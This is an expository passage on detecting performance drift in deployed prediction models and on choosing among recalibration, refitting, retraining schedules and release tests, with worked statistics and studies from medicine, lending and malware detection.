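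Interim outcomes offer an earlier signal. Six months into a two-year loan, a lender knows whether the borrower has missed payments, though not whether the loan will default. The lender has to compare loans of the same age, because borrowers with newer loans have had less time to miss payments. Suppose 3% of earlier borrowers had missed two payments after six months. By the formula for sample size, the lender needs about 540 six-month-old loans to detect a rise to 5%. That would reveal a problem up to 18 months before the final outcomes are known.

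Like any proxy, missed payments can drift. If the lender starts offering payment holidays, fewer borrowers will miss payments even if just as many eventually default. The lender can check for this by comparing its six-month figures with the final results as older loans mature.

Label-free monitoring can also help when the outcome is already available but somebody has to be paid to record it. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) uses a label-free alarm to decide when to buy labels. Its more successful method tracks the classifier's uncertainty. If the average uncertainty rises by more than chance would explain, the method requests labels for cases just before and just after the suspected change. It trains one classifier on the earlier cases and tests it on the later ones, then trains another on the later cases and tests it on the earlier ones. If either classifier does much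 worse than classifiers trained and tested on randomly shuffled cases, the method confirms the drift.

The table compares this method with DDM, which used every label, on three real datasets.

| Dataset | Share of labels used | Accuracy | Accuracy with DDM | Accuracy with no updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet messages | 31% | 85% | 83% | 57% |
| Typing patterns | 14% | 88% | 67% | 56% |
| Body posture | 15% | 56% | 54% | 46% |

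These are good results for so few labels, although on the typing data the method found only about one in seven of the changes. The second stage can reject false alarms but can't detect a change that the first stage missed. On an artificial dataset with concept drift that left the inputs unchanged, the method therefore used no labels and detected no changes, while DDM detected them well.

An organisation should therefore spend part of its labelling budget on regular random samples rather than use it all to respond to alarms. With 1,200 labels a year, it could label 50 random cases every month and keep the other 600 for suspected changes. The monthly samples would together reach 73 labels within two months, enough to detect a sudden rise from 6% to 14% in a single planned test. After an alarm, the reserve would allow a quick check for a rise to 10%, which needs 260 labels.

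Zhang and colleagues also tested their method with true labels at only some time steps, and it still raised an alarm sooner than a method that used only the true labels. But for the unlabelled steps, they used a bound that assumes a certain relationship between the model's uncertainty and its errors. Drift can break that relationship, so the limit on false alarms holds only under further assumptions.

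### Standards and legal duties

All these tests need an error rate measured before launch, a tolerance and a source of true labels. Many organisations lack them, according to Rao, Keller and colleagues in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

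Participants reported a shortage of good ground-truth datasets and trusted standards for monitoring. They asked how to set performance baselines and how large a deviation should trigger a review. They also had trouble detecting when a model was out of date, and some didn't know what to do after an alarm. Cost and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff were further obstacles.

The NIST report concentrates on generative AI, where a single correct answer may be hard to define, though it says its concepts also apply to other machine learning. It collects opinions and examples, so it can't show how common each problem is. It also sets no standards, so an organisation starting to monitor a model has to choose its own tolerance, for example by working out how many extra errors would cost more than a review of the model.

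The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. High-risk systems include many that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, but not those that detect financial fraud. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. They may get the data from the organisations that use the system or from other sources.

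The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers can find the date that applies to their system in the current consolidated text.

Article 72 is much less specific than the US rules for emissions models, which set the number of test runs and the largest permitted error. It doesn't require a random audit sample or a minimum number of labels. Solozobov adds that rules of this kind assume access to outcomes that may not exist yet. A lender with two-year loans could collect performance data from the first day, but for most of the first two years it would have mainly inputs, scores and missed payments.

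## Retraining and other corrections

Once an organisation knows that its model has got worse, it has to find out why, because some corrections need far more new data than others. Repairing a broken data feed often requires no new labels, while training a new model may require thousands. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of how hospitals can implement such tools, therefore advises departments to look for the cause before deciding whether to retrain.

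### Matching the correction to the change

The table lists the main corrections, starting with those that need the least new data.

| Correction | New data needed | Problem it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an input | No labels | Faulty, late or missing data |
| Move the decision threshold | The new outcome frequency | Label shift, if only one decision depends on the score |
| Recalibrate the intercept | Hundreds of labels, or more if the outcome is rare | Label shift |
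| Recalibrate intercept and slope | Somewhat more | Predictions that have become too extreme or too cautious |
| Retrain on recent data | Often several thousand labels | Concept drift, or new kinds of cases |
| Add new inputs | Labels and the new inputs for the same cases | Changes that the old inputs do not reflect |

Withdrawing the model requires no new data, and it makes sense when errors are dangerous and a repair would take too long. The University of Michigan Hospital withdrew its sepsis system for these reasons in April 2020. Without a model, however, staff have to rely on an older rule or their own judgement, which may be less accurate than the drifting model.

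Covariate shift often needs no correction. In the two-valued example, both of the model's probabilities stayed correct, so no new model with the same input could have done better. Retraining helps with covariate shift only if the new cases come from a region that the old data covered poorly.

Label shift has a simple and exact remedy. When the outcome in the example rose from 22% to 44% of cases, its odds rose by a factor of 2.79 at every value of x. Suppose doctors treat patients whose risk is above 20%, or odds of 0.25. They can keep the old scores and lower the threshold to odds of 0.25/2.79, or a score of about 8%. This corrects only that decision, so if people also read the probabilities or add them up, the organisation has to correct the probabilities themselves.

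Sometimes no model that uses the old inputs can recover the lost accuracy. After the concept drift in the example, the outcome occurred in only 50% of cases with x = 1. A retrained model would give the right probability, but its accuracy would still be 86%, because x had become a much weaker predictor of the outcome. Only a new input could restore the lost accuracy. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* mentions QRISK, a British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, whose developers update it every year and have also added new predictors.

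### Recalibration

Recalibration keeps the model and passes its output through a simple formula. If p is the model's probability and logit(p) is its log-odds, the corrected probability p′ is given by

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

An analyst estimates the intercept a and the slope b from recent labelled cases. Intercept recalibration fixes b at 1, so it multiplies all the odds by the same factor, as label shift does. In the example, a = 1.02 turns 5% into 13% and 90% into 96%. A slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, which is what Systems A and B in Kopanitsa's hospital study needed. Correcting Google Flu Trends with older CDC reports was a similar repair.

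Neither adjustment changes how the model ranks cases (unless b is zero or negative), so recalibration can't restore lost discrimination. It can also hide concept drift. After the drift in the example, an analyst could set a = −1.55 to bring the average prediction down to the true rate of 14%, but the model would then predict 66% where the true rate was 50%, and 1% where it was 5%. The analyst therefore has to check calibration across the range of scores as well as on average. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* also warns that simple recalibration may not be enough when the effects of individual inputs have changed.

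Refitting re-estimates every effect separately. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* reports three updates that adapted a model of complications after lung surgery to Chinese patients. The first changed only the intercept, from −2.465 to −3.119, which roughly halved the predicted odds. The second also multiplied all eight coefficients by about 1.34. The third refitted the model, and the coefficient for open-chest surgery went from 0.497 to −0.917, so the operation lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. The c-statistic improved only from 0.694 to 0.703. The reversal may reflect a real difference between hospitals, but a small sample can also produce one by chance.

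In other cases recalibration achieves most of the possible improvement. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compared updates to a model that predicts the outcomes of early pregnancies that doctors can't yet locate. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. On more recent data the original model scored 0.172. Recalibrating the intercept reduced this to 0.165, recalibrating the slope as well reduced it to 0.158, and refitting the model reduced it to 0.157. Letting the inputs' effects take new shapes gave 0.153, and adding a hormone measurement gave 0.150.

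### When refitting does harm

A refitted model can be worse than the outdated one it replaces. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, studied a score that estimates which US high-school students have attempted suicide in the past year. They fitted it to answers to 14 questions from a 2015 survey, on subjects such as bullying, sleep and smoking, and applied it unchanged to four later surveys up to 2023. Its c-statistic stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

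Ma and colleagues then updated the score with between 250 and 4,000 newly labelled students and tested each version on students from other sampling areas. They repeated this 50 times for each survey. With 250 labels, refitting lowered the c-statistic by 0.036 to 0.043 compared with leaving the score alone. Intercept recalibration beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Refitting probably did worse because a typical sample of 250 included only 19 to 27 students who had reported an attempt, too few to re-estimate the effects of 14 answers.

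Even with 1,000 labels, the refitted scores ranked students less well than the original. In 2021 the original score was still well calibrated, so updating it with a small sample mainly added random error. A score trained on the more recent 2021 survey overestimated risk in 2023 slightly more than the one from 2015. These results favour recalibration partly because the effects of the answers had changed little. A score that had lost much of its discrimination would have gained more from refitting.

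*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* compared ways of updating a model of death from Covid-19 within 70 days and found that none was best in every period. At the second test, refitting gave a c-index (the c-statistic for survival times) of 0.91, while the original model scored 0.94. A Bayesian update, which combines old estimates with new data, had earlier produced the worst result, 0.76. Updating this model automatically would sometimes have made it worse.

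### How much history to train on

Anyone who retrains a model has to decide how far back the training data should go. More cases reduce random error, but older cases describe a relationship that may no longer hold. With constants dropped, a standard result is

error ≈ √(d/n) + Δn

Here n is the number of most recent cases, and d measures the model's complexity. Δ is the drift per case, an upper limit on how much the distribution can change from one case to the next. The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

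n = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

With d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window n is about 2,900 cases. With ten times the drift, it falls to about 630, and the error roughly doubles even with the best window. Because the formula omits constants, these numbers show only how the best window shrinks as drift increases, not how many cases a particular bank or hospital needs.

The window only needs to be roughly right. Halving or doubling the best n raises the error in the formula by less than 15%. Since the best n is proportional to Δ to the power of −2/3, an analyst can misjudge the drift almost threefold and still be within a factor of two of the best window. Using ten years of data just because they are available can be a much bigger mistake.

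Helmbold and Long studied learning from a drifting distribution in the early 1990s. By 1998 Long had shown that an error proportional to the cube root of dΔ is achievable, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. But the methods needed an upper limit on the drift in advance, which is rarely known. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) removed this requirement in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest labelled case. At each step it calculates how much each candidate model's error rate differs between the latest r cases and the latest 2r. If the largest difference is small enough to be due to chance, it doubles the window, and otherwise it stops.

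Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give. The constant may be large, though, and checking every candidate model can be hard when the models are complicated. The theory also suits slow, steady drift better than sudden change. A practical substitute is to train a model on each of several windows, such as six months, one year and three years, and compare the models on recent labelled cases left out of all the windows.

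Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested different windows for updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated it every quarter on US data from 2010 to 2015. A quarter contained about 456 patients and 60 deaths, and refitting the model required 15 new estimates.

| Data for each update | Refit: c-statistic | Refit: calibration slope | Intercept only: c-statistic | Intercept only: calibration slope |
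|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Latest 2 quarters | 0.588 | 0.36 | 0.605 | 0.77 |
| Latest 4 quarters | 0.594 | 0.53 | 0.607 | 0.80 |
| Latest 8 quarters | 0.602 | 0.76 | 0.608 | 0.80 |

The model without updates had a c-statistic of 0.603 and a slope of 0.79, and refitting needed two years of data to match it on these measures. The two-year refit did improve the Brier score, from 0.118 to 0.113, because mortality had fallen and the old model predicted too many deaths. Recalibrating the intercept also achieved 0.113, with only one quarter of data. Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that every updating method improved the Brier score, but refitting on one quarter scored 0.118, the same as the model without updates, so any improvement from that method was negligible at best.

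They also tried a procedure that uses statistical tests each quarter to choose between no update, recalibration and refitting. With one quarter of data, it did better than constant refitting but worse than adjusting only the intercept. All of these results are somewhat optimistic, because the simulation updated the model with one-year outcomes before a hospital would have known them. In practice, each update would have used data about a year older.

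### Scheduled and triggered retraining

An organisation can retrain a model on fixed dates or wait for a drift alarm. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two approaches in simulations with a simple linear model. In the main experiment, the data drifted halfway through a stream of 10,000 cases, and each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One alarm-based policy retrained when the recent error rate was high, and the other when the drift detector ADWIN raised an alarm. The table shows accuracy after the drift began.

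| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| High recent error rate | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did better than the triggers under sudden and gradual drift. Random fluctuations often set off the error-rate trigger before anything had changed, and when retraining was quick, these false alarms used up its retraining allowance. ADWIN, by contrast, often missed gradual drift. The triggers did somewhat better than the schedule when the old and new relationships kept alternating, because a schedule coincided with the changes only by luck, but this advantage could have been due to chance.

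The result is weaker evidence against triggers than it first appears. In simulations where training and deployment took longer, the program couldn't start another retrain until the previous one had finished. This forced pause raised the error-rate trigger's accuracy after sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, about as good as the schedule. A minimum wait between retrains might therefore fix much of the problem. Dasari also assumed that every label arrived immediately, which favours a trigger based on errors. When the model could make a small update after each of these labels, retraining it from scratch made no practical difference, regardless of timing.

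Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) had better results with triggers in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. They retrained malware classifiers only when a label-free method detected a change in the programs' features. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with constant retraining, and they had to train far fewer models. But they tuned the classifiers on the test data, so, as they acknowledge, their results are an upper bound on performance rather than a realistic estimate. A label-free trigger also saves only computing and the labels for unnecessary retrains, because someone still has to label the new malware before a classifier can learn from it.

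Cost matters as much as timing. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, minimise

total cost = cost per retrain × number of retrains + cost per error × number of errors

Regol and colleagues ran one test on electricity prices in which each retraining carried the same penalty as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong. The best possible schedule, which could be calculated only with hindsight, retrained 5.6 times on average, while the standard ADWIN policy retrained once. When they raised the penalty to 90%, the best schedule never retrained, but ADWIN still retrained once because it couldn't take the penalty into account. Their own method, which forecasts the accuracy of future models, retrained 2.5 times at the lower penalty and 0.1 times at the higher one, closer to the best schedule than ADWIN in both cases.

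### Five years in a children's emergency department

The value of frequent retraining is easiest to judge when errors are measured in a practical unit, such as hospital beds. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used data from 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia. The model estimates each child's chance of admission from information available on arrival, such as the urgency rating, the complaint, the nurse's notes and earlier visits. Adding these chances together forecasts how many beds the day's patients will need.

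The data covered July 2018 to June 2024. Williams and colleagues used the first year for initial training and validation, then replayed the other five years in order, always training on cases that came before the ones they tested. They compared nine retraining schedules with a model they never retrained. Bed error is the average daily difference between forecast and actual admissions.

| Retraining | c-statistic | Bed error |
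|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every 2 months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every 3 months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every 6 months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every 2 years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every 3 years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Bed error did not differ clearly, in statistical terms, between weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining, but it was higher at all the longer intervals. It didn't rise steadily with the interval, since retraining every six months beat retraining every three. Long intervals allow few retrains, so much may depend on whether one happens to follow a large change. The largest change came in early 2022, when Covid-19 spread widely in Western Australia.

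The never-retrained model's bed error rose from 2.7 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024 because it predicted too few admissions. Over the five years, its Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.113 for weekly retraining. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.052, compared with 0.031. Giving every child the average admission rate of 20.2% would produce a Brier score of 0.161, so the never-retrained model's advantage over that forecast was about a fifth smaller than that of the model retrained weekly.

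Retraining took about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors, so monthly retraining takes about an hour a year. In a hospital that admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department, it reduces the bed error by about five beds a day compared with never retraining. That is well worth the computing time if managers act on the forecasts. Weekly retraining is hard to justify because it would improve the forecast by at most another 0.16 beds, and the hospital would have to check four times as many new models.

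Williams and colleagues compared only retraining schedules, but a simpler monthly correction to the intercept might have recovered much of the gain without retraining. Most of the old model's loss was in calibration, and its calibration intercept of 0.321 suggests that the odds of admission were typically about 1.4 times what it predicted. The hospital in the study also learns within hours or days whether it admitted a child, whereas a lender that waits two years for its labels couldn't keep a model up to date by retraining it every month.

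### Models that learn from their own output

Regular retraining does not replace monitoring, even though it keeps the model recent. A new model depends on the quality of its labels, which the old model may have influenced. In the simplest case, an organisation fills gaps in its records with predictions and later trains a new model on those records.

In the two-valued example of concept drift, the true rate for x = 1 has fallen to 50% but the model still gives 90%. Suppose the database stores the model's more likely answer when nobody has measured an outcome, which is "yes" for x = 1 and "no" for x = 0. The table shows what happens if developers train a new model on these records and test it on other records of the same kind.

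| Labels in the records | New model's probability for x = 1 | Accuracy in the test | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measured | 50% | 86% | 86% |
| 10% measured, 90% predicted | 95% | 98.6% | 86% |
| All predicted | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Retraining has made the model more confident in its error at x = 1, and the test doesn't reveal this. Adding a few measured labels to many predicted ones barely helps, even though training on the measured labels alone would correct the probability at once. Staff therefore need to mark which labels come from measurements.

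The error would grow more slowly, or not at all, if the database stored "yes" at random in 90% of cases with x = 1. The next model would then learn 90% again, which is still wrong but no worse. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found a similar pattern in image and language models that learned partly from earlier models' output. Retraining could make the models more useful while amplifying their biases, but the biases grew less when the models' output resembled a random sample of the data.

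A deployed model can influence the real outcomes later used to retrain it. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) gives the example of a system that predicts house prices. If buyers follow its estimates, the sale prices it is later trained on partly reflect its own predictions. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the same danger in policing, where a model trained on recorded crime can repeatedly send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate.

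A successful medical alarm creates a different loop. In the earlier hospital example, treatment after an alarm cut high-risk patients' chance of getting worse from 40% to 10%. If the hospital retrains on these records, the new model will predict a 10% risk for such patients. With an alarm threshold of 20%, they no longer trigger an alarm, doctors stop the extra treatment, and 40% of them get worse, as before. The next retraining restores the alarm and the cycle repeats, so every second model fails to warn about these patients even though their illness hasn't changed.

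Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this problem for scores that already guide treatment. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, study a related loop in which doctors let an imperfect model change their decisions. They found that the c-statistic was misleading and that a rise in false positives was a more reliable sign of the problem. Updating the model with only the newest cases made it more vulnerable to this loop than refitting it on all the data. Although a short window protects against drift, this result is a reason to use a longer one when the model strongly influences its labels.

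*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests removing outcomes that the model may have influenced. But deleting patients who had an alarm would leave the new model with few high-risk cases to learn from, which is the selective labels problem again. Where it is ethical, withholding some alarms or approving some loans at random provides better training data.

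### Testing a retrained model before release

A retrained model needs the same scrutiny as the original. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating every test that the original model had to pass. A retrained model needs checking even when it is meant to reproduce the original. The developers of Scotland's emergency-admission score couldn't take the trained model out of a secure research environment, so they trained it again elsewhere. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that they couldn't match the training process exactly and therefore compared the c-statistic and calibration of the two versions.

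The fairest test scores the old and new models on the same audit cases, with none of those cases used in training. Cases on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to choose between them. If the new model alone is right on A cases and the old one alone is right on B, the test statistic is

z = (A − B) / √(A + B)

Suppose the old model gets 140 of 1,000 audit cases wrong and the new one gets 120 wrong, with 60 cases that only the old model gets wrong (A) and 40 that only the new one gets wrong (B). Then z is 2.0, and a new model that was no better would do this well only about 2% of the time. With 200 audit cases and the same rates, A = 12 and B = 8, so z is 0.9 and the improvement could easily be luck.

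Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* Their system first sends 20% of new cases to the retrained model, then all of them, while the old model keeps running in the background. The new model takes over if z is at least 1, a lenient standard that a model with no real advantage would meet about 16% of the time. If the new model does clearly worse, the system restores the old one. If the system detects corrupted inputs during a test, it also blocks retraining for a time.

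Removing the release test improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams when one retrain was counted as equal to one wrong prediction. This is probably because the outdated model kept making errors while the new one waited for labels. With the default settings, about 6,400 cases passed between the start of the drift and the new model's release. Even on a stream with subtly corrupted inputs, where a release test should be most useful, the full system did worse than retraining without the test.

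These results are a good argument for short tests when retraining takes few resources and individual errors do little harm. They are weaker evidence for short tests in a hospital, because Sadeghian and colleagues weighted all errors equally, whereas a bad sepsis model could miss the patients who most need treatment. The hospital should also compare the two models within important patient groups and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

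An organisation can use this quarter's audit labels for both testing and retraining, as long as it finishes testing before it adds them to the training data. It then needs a fresh random sample to test the next model.
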